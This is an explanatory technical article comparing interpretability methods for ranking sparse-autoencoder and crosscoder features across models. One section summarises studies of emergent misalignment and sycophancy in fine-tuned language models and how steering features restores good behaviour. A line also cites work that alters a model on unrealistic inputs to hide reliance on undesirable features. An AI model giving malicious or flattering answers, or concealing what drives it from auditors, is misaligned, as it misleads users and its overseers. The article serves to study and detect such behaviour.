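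4. Average the estimates over a batch of prompts.
5. Set average effects below 0.1 to zero.
6. Take the absolute values for the two models, e₁ and e₂, and calculate e₂ / (e₁ + e₂).

If a feature's effect on a task is 0.4 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, the ratio is 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2, so the first model relies on the feature much more for that task. With three models, each effect is divided by the sum of all three. For example, a feature for the word "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 in three successive versions of one model.

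The first step computes m, the margin introduced earlier between two outputs, but with the sign reversed. Both log probabilities contain the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the subtraction, so m is the wrong word's logit minus the correct word's.

The estimate in the third step is

−uᵢ × (1/10) × Σ ∂m/∂uᵢ(αu), with α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9

The ten points include the zero baseline but not the actual coefficients. If the gradient grows steadily from zero, the estimate is 10% too low. The coefficients also all change together along the line, so the estimate can differ from the effect of removing one feature alone, as in the earlier example of a saturated output.

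### What the ratio leaves out

Without a threshold, effects of 0.004 and 0.001 would also give a ratio of 0.2, although the feature would hardly matter to either model. The threshold removes such cases, but effects of 4 and 1 still give the same ratio as effects of 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio shows only how a feature's effect is divided between the models, so the effect sizes have to appear beside it.

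The threshold can also make a feature look specific to one model when both models rely on it almost equally. Suppose the feature's effect is 0.11 in the first model and 0.09 in the second, and only the second effect falls below the threshold. That effect is set to zero, and the ratio drops from 0.45 to 0. A ratio of exactly 0 or 1 is therefore worth checking against the unthresholded effects.

Taking absolute values hides the direction of an effect. If a feature helps the correct answer by 0.3 in one model and hurts it by 0.3 in the other, its ratio is 0.5, as if both models used it the same way. Effects can also cancel earlier, in the batch average. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.1 threshold applies to absolute values. If applied as written, the threshold would also set every negative effect to zero, making the absolute values in the last step unnecessary.

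The ratio also depends on the scale of each model's outputs. Doubling all the second model's logits would raise a ratio of 0.5 to 0.67, unless the analyst first normalises each model's effects.

Finally, errors in the crosscoder can distort the ratio. Bayazit and colleagues use the L1 penalty, with λ = 2. If complete shrinkage has set a feature's direction in one model to zero, removing the feature has no effect on that model, so the ratio is exactly 0 or 1, even if the original activations contain the concept and the model uses it. Repeating the analysis with BatchTopK training would show how many of the extreme ratios remain.

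### Tracking features through training

Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints (versions saved during training) of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models with about 1 billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations and trained crosscoders on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens from each model's training data or, for BLOOM, similar text. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Pythia's accuracy on the agreement task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed about the same.

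The features continued to change after that. In the earlier versions, many important features responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" or "-ists". In the later ones, more of them responded to broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The 4-billion and 286-billion versions shared many of their most important features, but each also had some that were important mainly in that version, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

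The early version of BLOOM, which was trained on several languages, often had separate features for different languages. Later versions had more features that worked across languages, such as one for relative pronouns in five languages. By the last version, the features most important for agreement overlapped more across languages, especially those written in Latin script. The overlap was smaller for Hindi and Arabic.

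The people who described the features did not see the features' ratios, which reduces the risk that they read a pattern into the features. But these findings cover only one layer and one grammatical task, and some of the features specific to one checkpoint may come from the L1 penalty.

### The check against ablation

To test the ratio, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects on each of four agreement tasks and removed them one at a time. They divided the resulting change in the log-probability difference in the later checkpoint by the change in the earlier one. They then calculated the rank correlation of this quotient with the relative indirect effect and with the relative decoder norm. The averages over the four tasks were:

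| Checkpoints (tokens) | Relative decoder norm | Relative indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia, 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia, 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo, 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo, 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo, 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

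The relative indirect effect did better for five of the six pairs, and the decoder norm did better for OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues report that the relative indirect effect averages 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, against 0.787 and 0.843 for the decoder norm. The Pythia figures match the table, but the OLMo rows average 0.939 for the relative indirect effect and 0.888 for the decoder norm. This reduces the relative indirect effect's advantage for OLMo from 0.11 to about 0.05.

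High correlations for the relative indirect effect are unsurprising, because it estimates the same kind of effect that the test measures. If r is the second effect divided by the first, the ratio is r / (1 + r), which puts features in the same order as r. With perfect estimates and no threshold, the rank correlation would be 1. The test therefore shows that ten steps of integrated gradients approximate single ablations well for the top features, but not that ablation is the right measure of importance or that the estimates are equally good for features with small effects.

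The decoder norm's result is more surprising because calculating the norm doesn't involve the task. Between checkpoints of one model, a feature's decoder norm and its effect often change together, at least among the features that matter most. We can't assume that the same holds in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, which is a harder case.

### Two ways to find the features behind misaligned behaviour

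Researchers at OpenAI have looked for features that cause a particular behaviour, first by comparing two models and later by comparing two outputs of one model. Both methods use an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with about 2 million features, instead of a crosscoder.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car advice, also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They calculated each feature's average coefficient on 44 prompts before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by the increase. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent. Steering against these features reduced misalignment in the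 fine-tuned models.

The "toxic persona" feature, which had the strongest control over misalignment, ranked only tenth by increase in activation. The other nine features in the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd. The change in activation was good enough to narrow 2.1 million features down to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to the importance of those that remained.

Ranking by increase also misses features that the fine-tuning suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applied the same method to the 1,000 features that decreased most. Here the feature with the largest change, an "assistant persona" feature, was also the most effective at restoring good behaviour. Restoring it brought the misalignment score of every fine-tuned model below 1%. However, many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original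 model when suppressed. A feature's importance can therefore depend on the model and on whether the analyst adds or removes the feature.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, skip the comparison of models. They take a prompt to which one model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and collect a completion of each kind. For each token t of the prompt, they estimate how much a feature supported a completion:

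δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. The score is high if the feature is more active than usual and strengthening it would make the completion more probable. The researchers average the score over the tokens, subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, and average the differences over many pairs.

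Both completions follow the same prompt, so the second factor is the same for both and only the gradients differ. Suppose a feature's activation is 2 above average, and its gradient is −0.3 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. Its scores are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. Another feature is 5 above average and has a gradient of −0.2 for both completions, so it scores 1 for each and the difference is 0. This second feature is more active and supports the bad completion more strongly, but it doesn't help explain why the model chose that completion over the other.

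The calculation resembles Bayazit and colleagues' indirect effect, but it uses whole completions instead of single words, and its baseline is the average activation instead of zero. It also uses only one gradient, so it can fail when the output is saturated. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients as a refinement.

They compared the two rankings on two problems. One model gave malicious answers after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of completions), and another sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have (148 pairs). For each problem, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution difference and the top 100 by activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. In both cases, the attribution list had more features that could increase or reduce the behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect.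 They expected this, because only the attribution method selects features for their effect on the behaviour.

The same feature ranked first by attribution difference for both problems. It responds to emotionally charged political writing, and steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Results from both methods show that broad features of tone or character can drive misaligned behaviour, but it is unclear how closely this "provocative" feature corresponds to the toxic persona.

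| Method | What it compares | What it ranks features by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative decoder norm | Two models | Lengths of the feature's directions |
| Relative indirect effect | Two models on one task | Ratio of the feature's estimated effects |
| Activation difference | Two models on the same prompts | Change in the average coefficient |
| Attribution difference | Two outputs of one model | Difference in estimated support |

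Attribution between completions doesn't require a second model, so it is useful when no well-behaved version exists. But it requires examples of the bad behaviour, whereas an activation difference can appear before the behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found a clear increase in the toxic persona feature's activation when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was 0%.

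An attribution difference for one model doesn't show whether another model relies on the feature less. To find out, an analyst could use a crosscoder to match features between the two models, calculate the attribution difference in each for the same pairs of completions, and compare the scores. Choosing the completions is difficult. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend completions that the model itself produced, because attribution is meant to explain what caused them. But a well-behaved model may never produce the bad completion in a pair, in which case its score would describe how it processes another model's text.

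## Testing whether the importance scores are right

Nobody knows the true importance of a concept in a trained network, so analysts can't check the scores against correct answers. They can only change something and see whether the output responds as the scores predict. Deletion tests show whether the scores predict how the head responds to rebuilt activations, while RSVC's replacement test shows whether a difference between two models affects the output. In other tests, analysts plant a concept in the training data or compare the scores with the original model's output.

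### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

In a deletion test, the analyst sets a photo's concept coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and reruns the head after each step. The result is the area under the curve of outputs. A small area is good, because removing the most important concepts first should make the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them one at a time, so a large area is good. Fel and colleagues write that they restore concepts in increasing order of importance, but their optimality result requires restoring the most important concept first.

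Suppose three concepts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a logit of 10, and the head is linear.

| Order | Deletion outputs | Area | Insertion outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 10, 4, 1, 0 | 3.3 | 0, 6, 9, 10 | 6.7 |
| Least important first | 10, 9, 6, 0 | 6.7 | 0, 1, 4, 10 | 3.3 |

The two areas add up to 10 in both rows, so with a linear head the insertion test gives no information beyond the deletion test. With a non-linear head, the tests can differ. In the earlier saturated example with two coefficients of 1, deleting the first concept leaves the output at 1, but inserting it raises the output from 0 to 1.

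Both tests use only the order of the scores, so scores of 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as 6, 3 and 1. μFidelity also takes their sizes into account:

μF = correlation over random sets S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , s(u) − s(u with S set to zero) )

All the sets contain the same number of concepts. If we delete one concept at a time, the scores 100, 2 and 1 have a μFidelity of 0.92, while the correct scores have a μFidelity of 1. But doubling every score doesn't change the correlation, so μFidelity can't show whether the scores of two models are on the same scale. The completeness check would detect the doubling.

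Results on all three tests improved towards the end of a ResNet-50. Fel and colleagues' measures of dictionary quality were also best at the last layer, so the improvement may come from better concepts as well as better attributions. Integrated gradients is proven to be optimal on these tests for logits computed from the penultimate layer, so running the tests there can reveal a programming mistake but not a weakness in the method.

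### Activations that the model never produces

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable for two reasons. First, setting a concept's coefficient to zero is not guaranteed to remove that concept completely and leave the others intact. Second, the resulting activation may be unlike any that a real photo produces, and a non-linear head can behave unpredictably on such an activation.

Suppose that in every photo of a dog, the coefficients for ears and snout are equal. Two models have these heads:

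s₁(u) = u₁ + u₂ and s₂(u) = u₁ + u₂ + 10(u₁ − u₂)²

The two heads give the same output for every real photo. If both coefficients are 1, deleting the ears lowers the first output from 2 to 1 but raises the second from 2 to 11. Judged by the deletion test, ears would seem to be strong evidence against a dog in the second model. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each concept an attribution of 1 in both models, because the two coefficients stay equal along the whole path. In other cases, the integrated gradients path can also pass through unrealistic activations.

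Someone could exploit this weakness. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. Averaging the output over realistic values of a concept's coefficient is a more accurate way to remove the concept, but it requires a lot of computation.

Unpredictable behaviour is hardly a problem for a logit from a linear head, because each concept contributes the same amount whatever the other concepts are. For earlier layers, an analyst can measure how unusual the activations are. Fel and colleagues scored rebuilt activations by comparing them with the closest real ones. For a ResNet-50, the score was 0.29 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.36 for principal component analysis, where lower is better. Principal component analysis can produce negative values, which a ReLU layer never outputs.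 These scores are for activations with all their concepts present, but repeating the calculation after each deletion would show when the activations become unrealistic.

### RSVC's replacement test

RSVC's replacement test doesn't set a coefficient to zero. It inserts the value that the other model would predict. Kondapaneni and colleagues wanted to know whether low similarity affects a model's behaviour, since the regression might make its errors on photos where the concept doesn't matter. The test works as follows:

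1. Take the first model's coefficients U₁ for the patches of one class.
2. Replace the column for one concept with the coefficients predicted from the second model's activations. Leave the other columns unchanged.
3. Multiply the result by the first model's dictionary W₁ to rebuild the activations, and run the first model's head on them.
4. Do the same with coefficients predicted from the first model's own activations.
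5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4.
6. Repeat for every concept.

Step 4 provides the same-model baseline. Comparing with the original coefficients instead would blame the second model for errors that any linear regression makes.

The comparison in step 5 uses three measures: the average distance between the activations, the average KL divergence between the outputs, and the share of patches for which the predicted class is the same. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution p differs from another, q:

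KL(p, q) = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the classes

It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

We can try this on the invented photo of a dog on a lawn, which has one unit of dog's face and two units of grass. Suppose the first model's activations predict 1.9 units of grass and the second model's predict 0.5.

| | Same-model prediction | Cross-model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grass coefficient | 1.9 | 0.5 |
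| Rebuilt activation | (2, 5.7, 2.9) | (2, 1.5, 1.5) |
| St Bernard logit | 7 | 7 |
| Lawn mower logit | 6.6 | 1 |
| Probability of St Bernard | 0.60 | 0.998 |

The distance between the activations is 4.4, and the KL divergence of the cross-model output from the same-model output is 0.50. The predicted class is St Bernard in both cases, so the third measure shows no difference.

Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted these measures against the drop in similarity from the same-model score to the cross-model score, and coloured each concept by its importance. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the distance between activations grew as similarity fell. The KL divergence also grew for sufficiently important concepts, but the logits hardly changed for unimportant ones, however low the similarity was. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. The trends roughly held for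 the other three pairs of models, although the plots for vision transformers had a different shape.

Weighting differences by importance is useful because an unimportant concept with low similarity would otherwise count as a large difference between the models, even though replacing it hardly changes the output.

### What the replacement test leaves open

Some of these results follow from how the test works. Only one column of coefficients changes, so the distance between the activations for a patch is

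|û₂ − û₁| × ‖w‖

where û₂ and û₁ are the cross-model and same-model predictions and w is the concept's direction. Worse predictions therefore tend to increase the distance, whether or not the concept matters.

With a linear head, replacing a concept changes each class's logit by (û₂ − û₁) times the concept's readout weight for that class. An importance score calculated from a logit also contains that weight, so it should help predict the change in output. The score can still be a poor predictor, because it covers one class and the KL divergence covers all of them. In the invented example, grass has no importance for the St Bernard logit, but replacing it changes the probabilities a lot. Kondapaneni and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are uncommon in the models they tested.

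The test also replaces only one concept at a time, so it can't check Kondapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that concepts of medium similarity and importance act together. Suppose a model with a linear head scores St Bernard 6 points above lawn mower, and replacing any one of ten concepts lowers that margin by 1. No single replacement changes the prediction, but replacing all ten puts lawn mower ahead by 4. Replacing groups of concepts would test the conclusion directly.

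The paper shows the results in scatter plots but gives no statistic for how well importance predicts the change in output. It also doesn't test other importance scores, such as the plain readout weight or a concept's average coefficient, which might separate the harmless replacements from the harmful ones just as well. The ablation check on relative indirect effects, described in the previous section, does compare two scores.

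Finally, the test never uses the second model's output. It shows that the first model would behave differently with the second model's version of a concept, but not that this difference explains why the two models disagree on a photo. To test that, an analyst could take photos that the models classify differently and check whether replacing important concepts moves the first model's prediction towards the second model's. Replacing the same number of unimportant concepts would be the control.

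### A planted difference with a known answer

In real networks, we don't know which concepts should differ. The pink-square experiment described earlier avoids this problem because Kondapaneni and colleagues created the difference themselves. The square was 20 pixels wide and placed at random positions. It helped the first network identify common eiders but was useless to the second.

Every eider in the test photos had a square. If RSVC compared whole photos, the square would be present in all of them, and its coefficient would hardly vary. Cutting the photos into patches solves this, because only some of an eider's patches contain the square, so the regression can't substitute the eider's plumage for the square.

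The similarity score for the square was about zero. The patches where the regression overestimated the concept showed ordinary background, so the second network's activations apparently didn't distinguish the background from the square.

This experiment tests the similarity score, not the importance score. Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report an importance score for the square, so the experiment can't show whether integrated gradients would give it a high score. They trained the first network to use the square, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the network relied on it.

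The same setup could be a good test of importance. An analyst can produce each photo with and without the square, measure how much the eider score changes, and compare that change with the square concept's importance score. Photos without a square are realistic inputs, so this test avoids the main problem with setting coefficients to zero. The analyst could also train several networks with the square on 10%, 40% or 70% of the eiders and check whether the importance score rises with the measured effect. Kondapaneni and colleagues have published both trained networks with their code, so the first test wouldn't require training.

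Even a good result would show only that the scores work in an easy case. The square looks the same in every photo and has nothing to do with birds, whereas real differences between models are often spread over several partly shared concepts.

### Making the concepts part of the model

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid the gap between a model and its rebuilt version by making the rebuilt activations part of the model. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only the rebuilt activations to the later layers. Those layers are B-cos layers, which have no constants and multiply their input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. Each logit is therefore an exact sum over the concepts:

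logit = Σᵢ cᵢ, where cᵢ is the concept's coefficients times their input-dependent weights, summed over the image

The largest loss of accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% compared with the same network without the autoencoder.

They then ran a deletion test on 50 random ImageNet classes, using eight test images per class. All classes shared the same dictionaries, which had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. They ranked the concepts by contribution, by plain gradient and by Sobol indices, then deleted them in ranked order while tracking the top class's logit and the overall accuracy. In a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, deleting concepts in order of contribution produced the steepest drops, especially in earlier layers.

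In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that were active on every sample. They suspect that these concepts represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction because it has no constant terms. Deleting them may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, and their ranking still did better than the other two. Without this second test, a reader might have thought that a few recognisable patterns determined nearly every decision.

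The competing methods were fairly weak. The plain gradient doesn't account for how strongly a concept is present. The Sobol calculation used only 4 sets of random masks, compared with CRAFT's 32, and still needed more than 32,000 runs of the head per image. The test didn't include integrated gradients, so it doesn't show whether RSVC's scores would do worse. An analyst would also have to convert two existing models before comparing them with this method, and the results would describe the converted versions.

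### Calculating the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja take a different approach, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). They ask whether a reader could calculate the model's output from the concepts and their importance scores. For each class c, the surrogate multiplies every coefficient by its importance and adds the results:

ŷ_c = b_c + Σₖ (importance of concept k for class c) × (coefficient of concept k)

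Here b_c is the constant from the original model's last layer. SURF compares the result with the original logits and probabilities for all classes. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it lies between 0 and 1.

To check SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation of the last layer of a ResNet-50, which they had trained further on photos from 101 categories. The perfect explanation used the layer's own weights as concepts and importance scores. They then randomised the importance scores, and finally the concept directions as well. A good measure should report a larger error each time. They also tried two older measures, from the concept methods ICE and ConceptSHAP. The errors in the probabilities were:

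| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importance | 0.862 | 0 | 0.865 |
| Random importance and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the activations and runs the original head on them. It never uses the importance scores, so even random scores get a perfect result. Checking that a model keeps its accuracy on rebuilt activations therefore tests the dictionary, not the importance scores. ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small extra network on the concepts, gave the random explanation a better result than the perfect one.

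With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still predicted the same class as the model for 97.5% of the photos, even though its probabilities were badly wrong. Agreement between predictions can therefore miss large errors. It is also RSVC's third measure in the replacement test.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept methods with five concepts per class. These are the results for five of them on the same ResNet-50:

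| Method | Average logit error | Error in probabilities | Same predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

In MCD and HU-MCD, a concept can consist of several directions. The sparse autoencoder had the smallest errors, but its probabilities were still off by about a fifth. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the test on two other networks. The sparse autoencoder again had the smallest errors, although its probability error was 0.57 on one network. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

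This conclusion is too strong if we only want to rank concepts. SURF multiplies each concept's importance by its coefficient and sums the results, which gives the right output only if the importance scores are readout weights. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance. Suppose two concepts have coefficients of 1 and contribute 6 and 3 to a logit. Their Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2, so the surrogate outputs 1 instead of 9. The explanation fails the test even though it ranks the concepts correctly.

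Kumar and Ahuja mainly blame extracting a dictionary from one class and applying it to photos of other classes, which it reconstructs badly. RSVC also extracts concepts class by class, but it applies each dictionary only to photos that at least one of the two models assigns to the class. This problem should therefore affect RSVC less, though Kumar and Ahuja didn't test it.

The choice of test can also change which method looks better. The paper that introduced HU-MCD used a deletion test and found it more faithful than MCD. With SURF, HU-MCD did better only for small numbers of concepts, and MCD did better with more. For CRAFT and ICE, adding concepts brought little improvement or increased the errors. Kumar and Ahuja don't report how deletion tests rate the random explanations above, so their case against deletion is based on argument and earlier research. SURF works only for a model's last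 layer.

### When the scores describe the rebuilt model

SURF compares its result with the original output. Deletion, insertion, μFidelity and RSVC's replacement test all start from rebuilt activations, so they can't detect what the dictionary leaves out. For a linear head,

h(a) = h(uW) + (a − uW)·v

where v holds the weights for the class and the last term is the remainder's contribution to the logit.

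The remainder's contribution to the logit depends on both its size and its direction. The invented St Bernard head has the weights (2, −1, 3), so a remainder of length 1 can change the logit by anything from −3.7 to 3.7. Kumar and Ahuja likewise point out that a reconstruction error doesn't translate clearly into a prediction error.

This can distort a comparison between models. Suppose both models rely on grass, but the second model's dictionary has no grass concept. Grass will appear important only in the first model, even though the second model uses it through the remainder. A regression can still find grass in the second model's activations, so the similarity score will be high even though the importance scores differ.

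Kondapaneni and colleagues report reconstruction errors but not how much these errors change the models' outputs. The error was 656 for MAE and 191 for DINO, although both are vision transformers of the same size. MAE's larger error may partly reflect larger activations. A more useful check would be to run each head on the original and rebuilt activations, then report the average difference in the chosen output and how often the predicted class changes.

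### Concepts that overlap or occur together

If two concept directions are nearly parallel, a small change in the activation can shift importance from one concept to the other. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the head reads only the first unit.

| Activation | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0 | 2 | 0 and 2 |

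The output is 2 in both cases, but the first concept's importance drops to zero. The two concepts' combined importance is stable, so comparing it is safer than comparing their individual scores. The dot products between the concept directions, each scaled to length 1, show which concepts have this problem.

Concepts such as dog's face and grass can also occur together in the photos without having similar directions. If the dictionary separates them and the head is linear, integrated gradients gives grass no credit for the St Bernard logit, even if every St Bernard in the sample stands on grass. But if the two always appear in the same proportion, the dictionary may merge them into one direction, such as (2, 3, 2). The merged concept has a readout weight of 7, all of it due to the dog's face. An analyst who sees dogs on lawns in its top patches might wrongly conclude that the model relies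 on grass.

Co-occurrence can raise the similarity score too. If researchers always hold a bird in one hand when they photograph its leg ring, a model that recognises hands but not rings will still predict the ring concept well. Photos that show one concept without the other can reveal both problems. Without such photos, the data don't show which of the two concepts the model uses, but an analyst can create some by editing one concept out of existing photos.

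### A checklist for published comparisons

The questions below apply to any comparison of two models that weights concepts by importance. The second column answers them for RSVC.

| Question | RSVC |
|---|---|
| Which output and baseline do the scores refer to? | A zero baseline, but it's unclear whether the output is a logit or a probability |
| How does the paper combine attributions into one score? | It doesn't explain this step |
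| How much do the outputs change when rebuilt activations replace the originals? | It reports only the reconstruction errors |
| Do changes to important concepts affect the output more than changes to unimportant ones? | Yes, in the replacement test |
| Do random importance scores do worse on the same test? | It has no such control |
| Does the test also change several concepts together? | No |
| Is there a test with a known answer? | The pink square, but only for similarity |
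| Do the results hold for another seed or sample? | The average similarity of DINO and MAE did for a second seed, but there is no such test for importance |
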